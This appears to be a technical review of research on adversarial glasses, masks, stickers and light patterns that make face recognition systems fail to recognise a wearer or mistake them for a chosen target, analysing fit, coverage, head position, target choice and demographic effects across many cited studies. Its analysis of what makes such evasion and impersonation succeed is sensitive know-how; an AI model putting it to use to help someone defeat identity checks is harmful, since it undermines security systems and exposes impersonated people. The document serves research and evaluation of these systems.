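The simplified alignment matters more. Many systems fit five points (the eyes, the nose tip and the corners of the mouth) as closely as possible to standard positions, so the eyes alone don't set the scale. If the two people differ only in the distance between their pupils, and their faces are otherwise typically proportioned, the pattern will be only about a tenth smaller on the second person. If the second person's whole face is larger by the same ratio, the difference is 31% again.

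A tailored pattern avoids part of the problem, because the computer designs it from photographs of the wearer and can put each colour where it is needed on that face. But the same frames still leave fewer pixels for the pattern on a large face, and one wearer in the 2016 eyeglass study could dodge the smaller network only with larger frames.

### Height, tilt and distance from the skin

The same glasses can sit differently on two people with the same pupil distance. On a low nose bridge, the frames may sit 4 mm lower, which moves the pattern down by about 4 pixels in the example above and may uncover the eyebrows. If one ear is 5 mm higher than the other, the frames can tilt up to about 2 degrees. Alignment levels the eyes, so the frames stay crooked in the aligned image.

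A prominent nose bridge holds the glasses further from the skin, so they appear to shift more against the face when the head turns. For a turn of angle $\theta$, an object at distance $h$ in front of the skin appears to shift sideways by about $h \sin\theta$. At 20 degrees, frames 10 mm from the skin shift by 3.4 mm and frames 16 mm from it by 5.5 mm. A pattern could therefore work equally well on two people facing the camera but fail on one of them when both turn their heads.

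Head width also affects how an accessory sits. A wide head pushes the arms of the glasses apart and can bend the front, while on a narrow head the glasses may slip. A mask wraps further round a narrow face, so less of its pattern is visible from the front. If we treat the face as a cylinder, a spot 75 mm from the centre line, measured along the fabric, appears 59 mm from it in a frontal view of a narrow face (radius 65 mm) and 64 mm from it on a wide one (radius 80 mm).

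These are calculations, not observations of how accessories fail. Zolfi and colleagues argue that a face mask keeps a steady shape when worn, unlike the printed T-shirts in other research, and their corridor test supports this. One printed pattern hid 29 of 30 people from the system, though their noses, cheeks and chins must have differed considerably. The paper and fabric masks probably fitted differently too, yet the system recognised their wearers about equally rarely. But the researchers report no measurements of how well the masks fitted each person.

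### When the crop or the alignment changes

An accessory can also cause errors in the software that aligns the picture before recognition. Glasses put strong edges next to the eyes, and a mask hides the nose and mouth, so the software has to estimate three of the five alignment points. If it places each eye 2 pixels too far out, it will measure eyes that are 60 pixels apart as 64 pixels apart and shrink the picture by about 6%. The size of the error could depend on the wearer, for example on how close the rims come to the eyes.

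There is some evidence that small errors of this kind matter, though it comes from digital noise, not worn objects. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) added faint noise to 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities to stop a network from recognising them. They computed the noise for one crop of each face, then had the detector find the face again in the altered photograph. The noise moved the crop slightly, so that the old and new crops shared 93% to 94% of their combined area. For a square crop, that is equivalent to a sideways shift of only 3% to 4% of its width.

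With the strongest method, *LowKey*, this small change raised the average similarity between the altered and original photographs from -0.58 to -0.30. With a second method the average rose from -0.16 to 0, and with a third it hardly changed. The third method used random shifts and rotations while computing the noise, which may have protected it. Faint noise depends on fine detail, so a printed pattern with larger areas of colour would probably lose less of its effect from the same shift.

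Croft and colleagues tested seven face detectors, which crop faces more or less tightly, with the same recognition network. At least 99% of the altered photographs evaded recognition when the adversarial noise had been computed for the detector the system used, but as few as 22% did when it had been computed for a different one. The system's method of resizing the picture hardly mattered.

Similarity scores don't fully explain these rates. *LowKey* noise computed for one detector gave an average similarity of 0.39 on a second and 0.56 on a third, yet it succeeded more often on the third (96% against 66%). The researchers had set a separate threshold for each detector, so a higher score didn't always make recognition more likely. The overlap between two crops was also a poor predictor of how much the noise weakened, explaining only about 15% of the variation in the comparison where the researchers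 checked this.

This experiment varies the system but not the wearer, and it doesn't test alignment because its photographs are already aligned. The main lesson for comparing people is that results on one system may be a poor guide to results on another, even if both use the same network. Some people's hair, beards or chins may also cause a detector to crop their faces unusually, which would put a shared pattern in an unusual place. Researchers would have to compare crops between people to find out.

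### How researchers model fit

The simplest way to allow for an uncertain fit is to vary the accessory's placement at random while the program computes the pattern. The program looks for the pattern with the lowest average score over many placements, much as it averages over many faces to find a universal pattern.

Zolfi and colleagues shift and rotate their mask in this way. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* for *FaceAdv*, which puts several printed stickers on the face. They also vary the size of the stickers, because faces differ in size and the right printed size is hard to estimate from photographs.

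Random placement draws everyone's fit from the same range of positions. This works for a person whose glasses move up or down a little from day to day. But if someone's glasses always sit lower than any position in the simulation, the program never tries the pattern where that person will wear it.

Allowing for more variation can also weaken an attack under its original conditions. When Croft and colleagues computed *LowKey* noise for several detectors and resizing methods at once, its success on one detector that the original version had not used rose from 66% to 90%. The new version drew its detectors from a collection that includes this one, so the gain on an unfamiliar detector might be smaller. On the original detector, the noise still fooled the system but was much weaker, with average similarity going from -0.58 to -0.17. A printed pattern that barely worked in its ideal position might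 fail if it were weakened this much.

Another approach is to record the fit of a real object. According to Shen and colleagues, the 2019 eyeglass method used green marks to locate the frames in each photograph. The marks capture the height and tilt of the frames on a particular person, which random shifts can only approximate. They work less well when the person looks away, because the detector's crop may cut some of them off.

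Better modelling of fit might explain why the first author of the eyeglass studies dodged recognition much more often with the 2019 method than with the old one. But the 2019 method also generated its patterns differently, so either change could explain the improvement.

The third approach reconstructs the face in three dimensions. Zolfi and colleagues use software that estimates the depth of a face from a single photograph and unfolds its surface into a flat map. They use landmarks to position the mask on this map, then convert the result back into a picture, so the mask bends over the nose and turns with the head. *FaceAdv* attaches its stickers in a similar way and also estimates how light falls on the face to match the stickers' brightness to it.

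These reconstructions handle curved surfaces well, but they leave out the size difference in the pupil-distance example. Landmarks set the edges of the mask, so even a mask with a universal pattern stretches to fit each face and covers about the same share of it. A single photograph wouldn't reveal a face's true size, since a small face near the camera can look the same as a large one further away. Digital tests may therefore understate how much results differ between people who wear the same physical accessory.

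### How much of the face is covered, and where

The best available figures on size come from the sticker study by Shen and colleagues. They tested impersonation digitally with five volunteers, two targets and three sticker sizes, using 45 photographs of each volunteer. The table gives the share of images that each of three networks identified as the target.

| Area of each sticker, compared with the largest | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
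|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 89% | 99.8% |
| 81% | 36% | 79% | 95% |
| 64% | 17% | 58% | 90% |

In the pupil-distance example, the pattern keeps 69% of its area on the larger face, a figure between the two smaller sizes here. If glasses behaved like these stickers, that reduction in area could reduce a person's success by more than half on ArcFace but by at most a tenth on FaceNet. Facial size should therefore matter most when a pattern is only moderately effective.

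The comparison has a weakness, because the *FaceAdv* program learns its patterns for a given sticker size. The table therefore shows the effect of learning a pattern for a smaller sticker. A finished pattern worn on a larger face would cover a smaller share of it and also have its colours in the wrong places, so it might do worse. The test doesn't use the volunteers' own measurements, although Shen and colleagues note that some people have less room for a real sticker because its size is limited by the length of the nose and the gaps between facial features.

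The position of the stickers matters as well as the area they cover. The researchers tried ten combinations of positions, and the most successful one was different for each network. So facial features that make one position awkward might weaken the attack against one network but not another.

Yang, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition*, compared three larger shapes, each following the contours of the wearer's face. They computed the patterns on ArcFace for 400 pairs of wearer and target and then tried them digitally on other systems:

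| Region covered | ArcFace | CosFace | A commercial service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 97% | 59% | 54% |
| Eyes and nose | 100% | 82% | 87% |
| Lower face | 91% | 22% | 50% |

Covering the nose as well helped a lot on the systems the researchers had not used to compute the patterns. The lower-face shape did worst on all three systems, despite covering much of the face. In the *FACESEC* tests, by contrast, shared masks hid more people than shared glasses, but those were dodging attacks, which benefit more from simply hiding the wearer's features. The shapes compared here fit every wearer equally well by design, and the averages can't show whether covering the nose helps some people more than others.

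Area alone doesn't explain why accessories that work in digital images fail on real faces. Shen and colleagues also recreated the 2019 eyeglasses for their ten volunteers. CosFace identified the wearer as the target in 71% of digital images, but never when the volunteers wore the glasses in person. The researchers partly blame the small area of the frames, but the frames were just as small in the digital test, so something else must have contributed, such as the printing, the lighting or the fit.

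### Head position and light

In the physical tests of *FaceAdv*, volunteers wore stickers made for them and tried to impersonate three targets while holding their heads in five positions. Every turn or tilt was 20 degrees.

| Head position | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 4% | 29% | 54% |
| Turned to one side | 29% | 33% | 29% |
| Turned to the other side | 0% | 17% | 17% |
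| Raised | 13% | 42% | 17% |
| Lowered | 8% | 25% | 46% |

The stickers for ArcFace were mainly on the left side of the face. They worked best when the wearer turned that side towards the camera and never worked when the wearer turned it away. The FaceNet stickers were arranged symmetrically and worked best when the wearer looked straight ahead. Someone who habitually holds their head at a slight angle could therefore seem easy or hard to disguise, depending on where the stickers are. In the 2019 eyeglass study's regression, the effect of head position also depended on the network.

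These percentages come from fewer trials than they seem to. The paper describes ten volunteers and defines success as a share of video frames. But nearly all the physical impersonation rates are exact multiples of 1/24, and nearly all the dodging rates are multiples of 1/8, as they would be if the researchers had counted whole attempts by eight people, each with three impersonation targets. On this reading, the rise from 4% to 29% on ArcFace means that seven of the 24 pairs of wearer and target succeeded instead of one.

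On the same reading, seven of the eight people facing the camera would have dodged ArcFace at 30 cm, six at 50 cm and three at 70 cm. All eight would have dodged the other two networks at every distance. Each person had their own stickers, and the published results don't identify who was still recognized, so the differences between people could come from the face, the pattern or how the stickers were put on. Alignment scales the face to the same size at every distance, so the drop at 70 cm would have to come from lost detail or from chance.

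Yang and colleagues avoided such small numbers in their 2022 simulation by rendering 200 reconstructed faces at many angles and under different lighting. The table gives the success rates against ArcFace of glasses computed on CosFace with a simple method.

| What varied | Impersonation | Dodging |
|---|---|---|
| Head up or down | 10% | 45% |
| Head left or right | 13% | 27% |
| Light | 13% | 40% |
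| All three together | 5% | 68% |

Combining the changes made impersonation harder and dodging easier, probably because a turned face in unusual light looks less like any frontal photograph, whether of the target or of the wearer. Without the failure rate for bare faces under the same conditions, we can't tell how much of the 68% is due to the glasses.

The 200 faces have different shapes, but the published rates average over all of them and are broken down only by condition. The researchers could study the effects of shape by sorting the same images by face width or nose height. They couldn't study absolute size this way, because the simulated glasses are part of each face's surface and scale with it.

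### Which parts of the face carry the identity

Even if an accessory fitted everyone perfectly, it might hide features that are important for recognition on one face but not on another. Borsukiewicz, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Analyzing Person-Specific Patterns in Facial Recognition Tasks*, looked for such differences in photographs of 1,000 celebrities, using nine recognition networks.

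Their method compares two photographs of the same person and calculates which positions in the picture contribute to the match. Each layer of a network produces many grids of numbers, which record where the network has detected particular features. If $A_k$ is one of these grids and $g_k$ measures how strongly the similarity depends on each of its positions, the importance map is

$$M = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \max(0, g_k)\,A_k\right)$$

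A position gets a high value if the network detects a feature there that matters for the match. The researchers used early layers of each network, where the grids are fine enough to separate an eye from an eyebrow.

To compare two maps, they scaled each one so that its values add up to 1. With $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ as the two values at position $x$, the overlap is

$$\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)\,Q(x)}$$

The overlap is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with nothing in common. If each map spread its importance evenly over 100 pixels, and 40 of those pixels were the same in both maps, the overlap would be 0.4.

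The average overlap was 0.32 to 0.57 for two photographs of the same person and 0.04 to 0.13 for photographs of different people, depending on the network and layer. In the full results, the overlap for the same person is as low as 0.20 in a few layers, which is still above the highest value for different people.

Part of this gap may come from how Borsukiewicz and colleagues aligned the photographs. They describe rotating and shifting each person's pictures to match a reference picture of the same person, but no such step for pictures of different people. If two people's noses lie in different parts of the picture, their maps will barely overlap even if the network relies on the nose for both. The researchers also used a second measure that tolerates small misalignments better, based on how far the importance in one map would have to move to turn it into the other. By that measure, maps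 of different people were typically about twice as far apart as maps of one person, a clear but less dramatic difference.

To check that the maps pick out regions that matter, the researchers blacked out the most important pixels and measured how far the similarity fell. They chose the pixels using one network's maps and averaged the results over all nine networks.

| Share of the image blacked out | Fall in similarity, most important pixels | Fall in similarity, random pixels |
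|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.115 | 0.029 |
| 5% | 0.264 | 0.102 |
| 10% | 0.337 | 0.167 |

Photographs of the same person had an average similarity of just under 0.5, and blacking out a well-chosen 1% of the pixels lowered it by about a quarter, somewhat more for women than for men. As the covered area grows, the effect of well-chosen pixels falls from four times that of random pixels to twice. The original frames in the 2016 eyeglass study covered about 6% of the image, so the exact region covered by an object of that size would matter less than the 1% figures suggest.

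Random pixels are also a weak baseline, because many of them fall on hair or background. The center of the face is important for nearly everyone, so a single average map might do almost as well as a personal one. A better test would align two people's faces, then use one person's map to choose which pixels to black out in the other's photograph. If the similarity fell just as far as with the person's own map, the important regions would be much the same for everybody.

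In the detailed results for ten individuals, one person had 15% of the most important pixels on eyeglasses and only 0.2% on the eyes, while four others had no important pixels on glasses. Printed frames would replace the glasses that help the networks recognise the first person. Shen and colleagues made similar maps for four public figures before choosing their sticker positions. The networks mostly relied on areas near the eyes, nose and mouth, but for Arnold Schwarzenegger ArcFace also used the temples, which a face mask would leave uncovered.

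The facial regions that matter most for recognizing a person vary between photographs. In the averages for each of the ten people, the nose accounted for 18% to 25% of the most important pixels, but for one of them it ranged from 4% to 44% across individual comparisons. Expression, lighting and angle can all change which regions matter, so an accessory that covers a person's most important features on average could still miss them in many frames.

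These maps make it plausible that the same accessory affects people differently, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues didn't test adversarial patterns or count how many people avoided recognition. Black pixels also only remove information, whereas the computed pattern in the corridor test misled the system and hid nearly everyone without covering the eyes.

The volunteers' recordings from that test could help settle the question. Researchers could map which regions of each person's bare face matter most for recognition, calculate how much of that area the mask covers, and compare the coverage with how far the person's score fell with the plain and adversarial masks. If coverage predicts the fall only for the plain mask, differences in which regions matter would help explain why a plain mask hides some people better than others, but not why an adversarial mask does.

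## Impersonation: how the wearer and the target combine

Dodging depends on the wearer's similarity to their own enrolment image, while impersonation depends on their similarity to the target, which starts at a different level for each target. A wearer who dodges easily may therefore still be unable to impersonate a particular person. In the 2016 eyeglass study, the second author dodged recognition almost every time, but she passed as one target in 88% of images and as the other in only 16%. Sharif and colleagues suspected that some targets are particularly hard for some wearers to impersonate, but believed better patterns would help in those cases.

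### The pair effect

Success at impersonation can depend on the wearer, because accessories work better on some people, and on the target, because some people may be easy for everyone to impersonate. The pair effect is the part that these two leave unexplained. Suppose two wearers try the same two targets:

| | Target X | Target Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Wearer B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
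| Average | 65% | 45% | 55% |

Wearer A does 5 points better than the overall average, and target X is 10 points easier than average. Without a pair effect, A should pass as X in 55 + 5 + 10 = 70% of images. The actual rate is 90%, so the pair effect is +20 points. For wearer $i$ and target $j$, the calculation is

$$\text{pair effect} = y_{ij} - \bar{y}_i - \bar{y}_j + \bar{y}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is the success rate of the pair, $\bar{y}_i$ the wearer's average, $\bar{y}_j$ the target's average and $\bar{y}$ the overall average. Wearer A is the better impersonator on average, but B is twice as likely to pass as Y.

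### Reaching the threshold

Let $s$ be the similarity between the wearer's bare face and the target's enrolment image, and $g$ the amount that the accessory adds. A verification system accepts the wearer as the target if

$$s + g \geq \tau$$

Suppose the match threshold is 0.40 and an accessory adds 0.25 to a wearer's score with each of two targets. A wearer who starts at 0.20 with the first target and 0.05 with the second ends at 0.45 and 0.30, so only the first impersonation works. A second wearer with the starting scores reversed would succeed only with the second target. If the accessory lowered both wearers' scores against their own identities by the same amount, a dodging test would find no difference between them.

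In identification, the target must also outscore the wearer and everyone else on file. That can fail even when the target's score rises a lot, because an image can come much closer to the target without moving far from the wearer. *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations* (2026) reports average similarities before and after adding an adversarial patch:

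| Network | Similarity to the wearer | Similarity to the target | Successful impersonations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.18 → 0.48 | 27% |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.66 → 0.77 | 54% |

On FaceNet, the patch raised the target's score by 0.30 and lowered the wearer's by only 0.06. The average image still resembled the wearer more, so many images that passed verification as the target might have failed in identification. On ResNet50, the patch raised the target's score much less, yet impersonation succeeded twice as often. ResNet50 already gives unrelated people high similarity scores, which probably left a smaller gap to close.

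### Starting closer to the target

The simplest explanation of the pair effect is that some pairs start with a higher $s$. The most direct test is in *Invisible Mask* (2018). Zhou, Tang and colleagues used a cap to shine infrared light, which many ordinary cameras record, onto the wearer's face. In the main test, they simulated the light on photographs of three volunteers and tried to make FaceNet match each volunteer to the people in a large photo collection. The table gives the share of successful attempts, with the distances converted to cosine similarity. The threshold was 0.38.

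| Starting similarity to the target | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 | Volunteer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.38 | 75% | 76% | 73% |
| 0.23 to 0.30 | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | 14% | 19% | 19% |

Starting similarity mattered far more than which volunteer was tested, which had almost no effect. The light raised similarity to the target by an average of about 0.115 for each of the three volunteers, with differences of only about 0.001 between them. A volunteer who resembled more of the targets would still succeed more often, but only because of the higher starting similarity.

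Starting similarity only partly explains which attempts succeed, because the gain must also vary from pair to pair. If the light had always added 0.115, every attempt in the first row and none in the last would have succeeded, but about a quarter of the closest pairs failed and up to a fifth of the most distant ones succeeded. Some of this variation could come from the photographs, since there was only one of each volunteer.

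The researchers left out pairs that started below 0.15 because they thought someone closer to the target should attempt those. In the only physical impersonation test, one person tried four targets from the closest group and eventually passed as all of them. This shows that the light can work on a real face, but not whether it can work for more distant targets.

If closer pairs are easier, gender and ethnic group should matter when choosing a target. Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues (2020) looked at this in *Face-Off*, while developing a program that alters photographs before people post them online. They observed that people of the same gender or race had closer embeddings on every network they used to compute the alterations. They call their observations inconclusive and had no way to find the best target except to try them all.

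### One target for 25 people

In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020), Nguyen, Arora and colleagues tested 50 people using visible light from a projector, with a pattern computed for each attempt. In the first test, 25 people tried to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson. In the second, 15 others each tried to impersonate one of three famous people. In the third, the remaining 10 each tried to impersonate the five people in a photo collection whom a recognition program rated most similar to them.

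| Test | FaceNet | SphereFace | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan Atkinson | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| One of three famous people | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | Not tested |
| Five most similar people | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | Not tested |
| Dodging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The similar targets were no easier to impersonate than Atkinson, even though few of the 25 people can have looked much like him. This seems to contradict the infrared results, but the projector can change the colours of much of the face, while the infrared cap adds only a few spots. Starting similarity should matter most when an accessory adds little to the target's score. If it adds 0.40, it hardly matters whether a wearer starts at 0.05 or 0.20.

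The scoring also favours success, because each attempt lasted about 30 seconds while the person moved their head, and a single image above the threshold was enough. The tests being compared also used different people, and with 23 successes in only 25 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from 74% to 99%.

Using one target for everyone removes differences between targets, but it can't separate the wearer effect from the pair effect. The two people who failed on FaceNet might have failed with any target, or only with Atkinson. The third test could help separate these effects, because each person had five targets. If most of the six failures on FaceNet came from two people, those people were probably poor impersonators. If six people failed once each, the cause was more likely the target, the pair or chance. Nguyen and colleagues publish only totals. They attribute the failures in the study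 to practical problems such as strong room light, poor focus and lighting that prevented face detection.

### Other people in between

As a second explanation, Sharif and colleagues suggested that in a large network, other people's identities lie between some wearers and their targets, so a pattern has to cross several decision boundaries. They had tested digital eyeglasses on a network that could identify 2,622 celebrities, from which they had built their two smaller networks. Impersonation worked in 91.67% of images on the large network and in all images on the smaller ones, which could identify ten and 143 people.

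In a classifier, a third person's output can prevent impersonation. Suppose the glasses raise the target's raw output to 5 and lower the wearer's to 2. The network will then identify the wearer as the target unless someone else's output is above 5, which is more likely when the network can identify more people. Adding people without changing the existing outputs can only make impersonation harder.

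The evidence is thin, however. The test on the largest network paired each of 20 wearers with one target and used three photographs per pair, so the 91.67% success rate is 55 of 60 images. The five failures could come from as few as two pairs. If two of the 50 pairs tested across the three networks failed by chance, both would belong to the largest network 16% of the time. If five pairs failed by chance, all five would belong to it less than 1% of the time, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many pairs the failures came from.

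When the researchers let the program alter the whole face, impersonation worked in every image on the same large network. So the other identities don't make impersonation impossible, though they may prevent it when the pattern is confined to eyeglass frames.

The smaller networks also produced failures when people wore real glasses. The first author passed as Clive Owen in only 16% of images on the ten-person network, which could have mistaken him for at most eight other people. He had trouble dodging that network too, so it was probably still recognizing him in most of the failures. The second author's 16% as Colin Powell on the 143-person network fits the hypothesis better. She dodged that network in every image with another pair of glasses, and Powell's average probability in the impersonation attempt was only 0.08, so the network may well have been classifying her as third people.

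In the 2019 tests, increasing the number of people on file from ten to 143 lowered the average impersonation rate from 96% to 40% on VGG but raised it from 64% to 71% on OpenFace, so other factors must also affect the rate.

An attack can use other identities as steps toward the target. Sharif and colleagues ran a digital test on a commercial service that returned only its three best matches. When the target was not among them, the program had no score to improve, so it aimed for a person the service did list and continued from there. The attack succeeded for all four wearer-target pairs, including two that the researchers had chosen because the target was not initially among the three best matches.

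Researchers could check whom the network identifies in failed images. If it identifies third people, they are blocking the impersonation. If it identifies the wearer, the glasses have not hidden the wearer well enough. Researchers could also remove everyone except the wearer and the target from the network's list and see whether the failed images now succeed.

In systems that compare embeddings with a threshold, other people's scores don't affect verification, because one image can match several people at once. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2021) calls such an image a "wolf sample". In identification, a third person with a higher score can still be returned instead of the target. This should be rare when embeddings are well separated, because a stranger is unlikely to score above 0.40 by chance. The wearer's own identity is a more likely obstacle, as in the patch test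 on FaceNet.

### A man recognised as Milla Jovovich

In the eyeglass study, the third author, a 41-year-old white man, passed as Milla Jovovich, a 40-year-old white woman, in 88% of images. The first author mostly failed to pass as Clive Owen, although both are men and visible resemblance would suggest an easier match. The third author's success was probably not due to one lucky pattern, because he reached 88% again in 2019 with new glasses against a new network.

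Both networks could only classify a face as one of ten people. To pass as Jovovich, the wearer didn't have to look much like her to either network, only more like her than like the other nine people, including himself. A system that compares embeddings would be harder to fool, because his embedding would have to be close to hers regardless of who else was enrolled.

Even there, gender might not be much of a barrier. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) found in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that people who share an attribute such as gender occupy a common region of the embedding space. When they mixed the main directions in which the embeddings of male faces vary, using different proportions, and turned the results back into pictures, the pictures still showed men.

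Such a region is large enough to come close to almost anyone. An embedding has length 1, so its squared components along $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1. For a random target, each direction accounts for $1/d$ of this total on average, and a region with $k$ directions accounts for $k/d$. The nearest point in the region therefore has a typical cosine similarity to the target of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

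With 100 directions and embeddings of 512 numbers, this value is 0.44. That is above the upper end of common thresholds, which Kim and colleagues put at about 0.34, so the male region should contain a match for a typical woman. They generated such faces for ArcFace. In 88% to 97% of attempts, ArcFace matched the face to the intended woman while other software classified it as male.

This fits the *Face-Off* observation that people of the same gender are closer on average. A man may start further from a female target than from a male one, but there are still male-looking faces that the network accepts as her. These faces are synthetic, though, and the generator could change every feature, whereas printed glasses cover only a small part of one man's face. The shared region helps explain why impersonation across genders is possible, but not why it worked for this pair.

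### People who resemble many others

Some people may be good impersonators because they start fairly close to many targets. In the biometric animal types, such a person is a wolf or a lamb. Suppose an accessory adds 0.25 to the similarity score and the match threshold is 0.40, so the wearer needs a starting similarity of at least 0.15. If one wearer's similarities to strangers average 0.05 and another's average 0.10, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first can impersonate about 2% of strangers and the second about 16%, roughly seven times as many. Researchers would see this as a wearer effect, although it comes entirely from starting similarity.

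How many people a single face can match depends on the network. If strangers have an average similarity of $c$, their average similarity to the centre of all the embeddings is $\sqrt{c}$. In the patch study, FaceNet gave unrelated people an average similarity of about 0.20, so their average similarity to the centre is about 0.45. That is above the threshold of 0.38 in the infrared study, so a face at the centre could match a large share of the population. If the average similarity between strangers is zero, the centre offers no such advantage. With a match threshold of $\tau$, one face could then match at most $1/\tau^2$ people whose embeddings are all at right angles to one another, which is six people at a threshold of 0.40.

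Every network has its own centre, so a face that resembles many people on one network may not do so on another. Research on master faces, the computer-generated "artificial wolves", mostly supports this. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) found that some master faces also worked on people and systems not used to make them. But *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* found that they generally transferred poorly to other networks, and noted that earlier tests had used older networks and little test data. Among real faces, the most frequent false match in Petrelli and colleagues' disguise tests changed when they switched to newer networks.

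Results from a digital attack suggest that how similar two faces are also depends on the network. *DiffAttack* (2026) uses an image generator to alter whole photographs. Before any alteration, 0.8% of the pairs from one photo collection matched on FaceNet and 13.6% matched on MobileFace, although both thresholds were meant to accept 1% of pairs of different people. The test used only a few target photographs, so one or two targets who resemble many people on MobileFace could account for much of the difference. An attacker who chose a target because the two faces were similar on one network could lose that advantage on the other.

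### Data that would separate the three effects

To separate the wearer, target and pair effects, researchers need several people to try the same several targets. Most studies don't do this:

| Study | Targets per wearer | Wearers per target | Effects the design can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, Atkinson test | 1 | 25 | None |
| Nguyen and colleagues, similar targets | 5 | Usually 1 | Wearer |
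| *DiffAttack* | 1 | Many | Target |
| *Invisible Mask* | Many | Up to 3 | All three, for three wearers |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | 9 | 9 | All three |

*DiffAttack* is described as robust to the choice of target. The study's design makes it possible to test this by comparing success rates for different targets, but the published rates combine all the targets. These rates also can't show whether some faces make better impersonators, because each face had only one target.

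Chandrasekaran and colleagues come closest to the right design. They used photographs of ten celebrities and tried to make each one match each of the other nine, giving 90 pairs. They also computed the alterations with several methods and two networks, which helps to average out chance variation between patterns. If that variation has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, averaging nine independent patterns per pair reduces the uncertainty from 30 points to 10.

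Their published graphs average over all 90 pairs. A table of the individual results would show whether some celebrities were good sources with every target, whether some were easy targets for everyone, and how much depended on the pair. Adding each pair's starting similarity would show how much of the pair effect comes from the two faces already being similar. These tests digitally altered whole faces, so researchers would still have to repeat them with real accessories, which can change much less of the image and may make starting similarity matter more.

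## Differences between demographic groups

If impersonation is easier when the wearer resembles the target, gender and ethnic group may affect whether it succeeds. They may also affect dodging. Tests of adversarial accessories rarely give results by group, so most of the evidence comes from digitally altered photographs and ordinary disguises.

Even when two groups clearly differ on average, group membership can be a poor predictor of how well an accessory works for an individual. Suppose an accessory works in 60% of attempts on average for one group and 50% for another of the same size, and success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Group membership then accounts for only 6% of the variance between people ($5^2/(5^2+20^2)$), and there is a 36% chance that the accessory works more often for a random member of the 50% group than for a random member of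 the 60% group. If the standard deviation within each group were 5 points, group membership would account for half of the variance.

### Clusters of similar faces

*Fairness Properties of Face Recognition and Obfuscation Systems* (Rosenberg, Tang and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that alter photographs so that face recognition misidentifies the people in them. The paper first examines how the FaceNet network arranges the faces of 5,749 people from a standard photo collection. Nobody had given the network any information about race or gender, but it still placed people of the same demographic group near one another. The clusters were tighter for groups with fewer people in the data.

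The members of a tight cluster are harder to tell apart. The table gives the share of genuine matches that FaceNet recognised when the threshold wrongly accepted at most 0.1% of pairs of different people. In one column, both people in each of these pairs belong to the same group, and in the other they can belong to any group.

| Group | Pairs tested | Same group | Any group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 10,000 | 96.2% | 96.8% |
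| Women | 5,000 | 85.2% | 94.4% |
| White | 10,000 | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Asian | 2,500 | 85.4% | 94.5% |
| Black | 1,240 | 92.4% | 97.4% |
| Indian | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The system needs a stricter threshold to avoid mistaking one woman for another, and it then misses 15% of genuine matches instead of 6%. The Indian figures come from far too few pairs to be meaningful. Petrelli and colleagues later misread the counts of pairs as counts of people, but the collection doesn't contain 10,000 people.

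### A model with two groups

To show what tight clusters do, Rosenberg and colleagues built a simplified model with a minority $a$ and a majority $b$. The average faces of the two groups, $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at a distance of 1. The model draws each person $\nu$ at random around the group's average, then draws each photograph $x$ at random around the person:

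$$\nu \sim N(\mu_g, \Sigma_g), \qquad x \sim N(\nu, \beta I)$$

Here $g$ is the person's group, $\Sigma_g$ describes how much people in that group differ, and $\beta$ describes how much photographs of one person differ. The minority has the same pattern of variation as the majority, but on a smaller scale:

$$\Sigma_a = \gamma\,\Sigma_b, \qquad 0 < \gamma \leq 1$$

When $\gamma$ is 1, both groups are equally spread out. The smaller $\gamma$ is, the more tightly the minority is packed relative to the majority.

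The model uses principal component analysis instead of a neural network. This method keeps the few directions along which the whole collection of faces varies most and discards the rest. Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much of a face is discarded, relative to the total variation within its group. This loss grows for the minority as $\gamma$ shrinks, because the directions the method keeps increasingly reflect differences among the majority.

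The model also gives the size of the change that moves a face out of its group. With only one direction kept, we can put the minority's average at -1 and the majority's at +1. A face counts as a member of whichever group makes its position more probable, so the border lies where the two probability densities are equal:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_a}\,e^{-(x+1)^2/2\sigma_a^2} = \frac{1}{\sigma_b}\,e^{-(x-1)^2/2\sigma_b^2}$$

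If both standard deviations are 1, the border is at 0, and an average face from either group has to move by 1 to cross it. If the minority's standard deviation is 0.25, the border shifts to -0.45. An average minority face then has to move by only 0.55, and an average majority face by 1.45.

The model assumes that minority clusters are tight and doesn't explain why they would be. Rosenberg and colleagues use $\gamma$ to represent a shortage of minority faces in the data, but drawing fewer people from a population doesn't make them more alike. A real network might place minority faces close together because it was trained on fewer of them and so distinguishes them less well. Principal component analysis can't reproduce this effect because it isn't trained to distinguish people.

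### Smaller changes that transfer less well

For the main experiment, Rosenberg and colleagues used the *Face-Off* program to alter photographs of 50 people from each group to match other people. On FaceNet, the program had to make larger alterations when the target belonged to a different group. The paper describes minority faces as needing stronger alterations in its introduction but weaker ones in a later passage.

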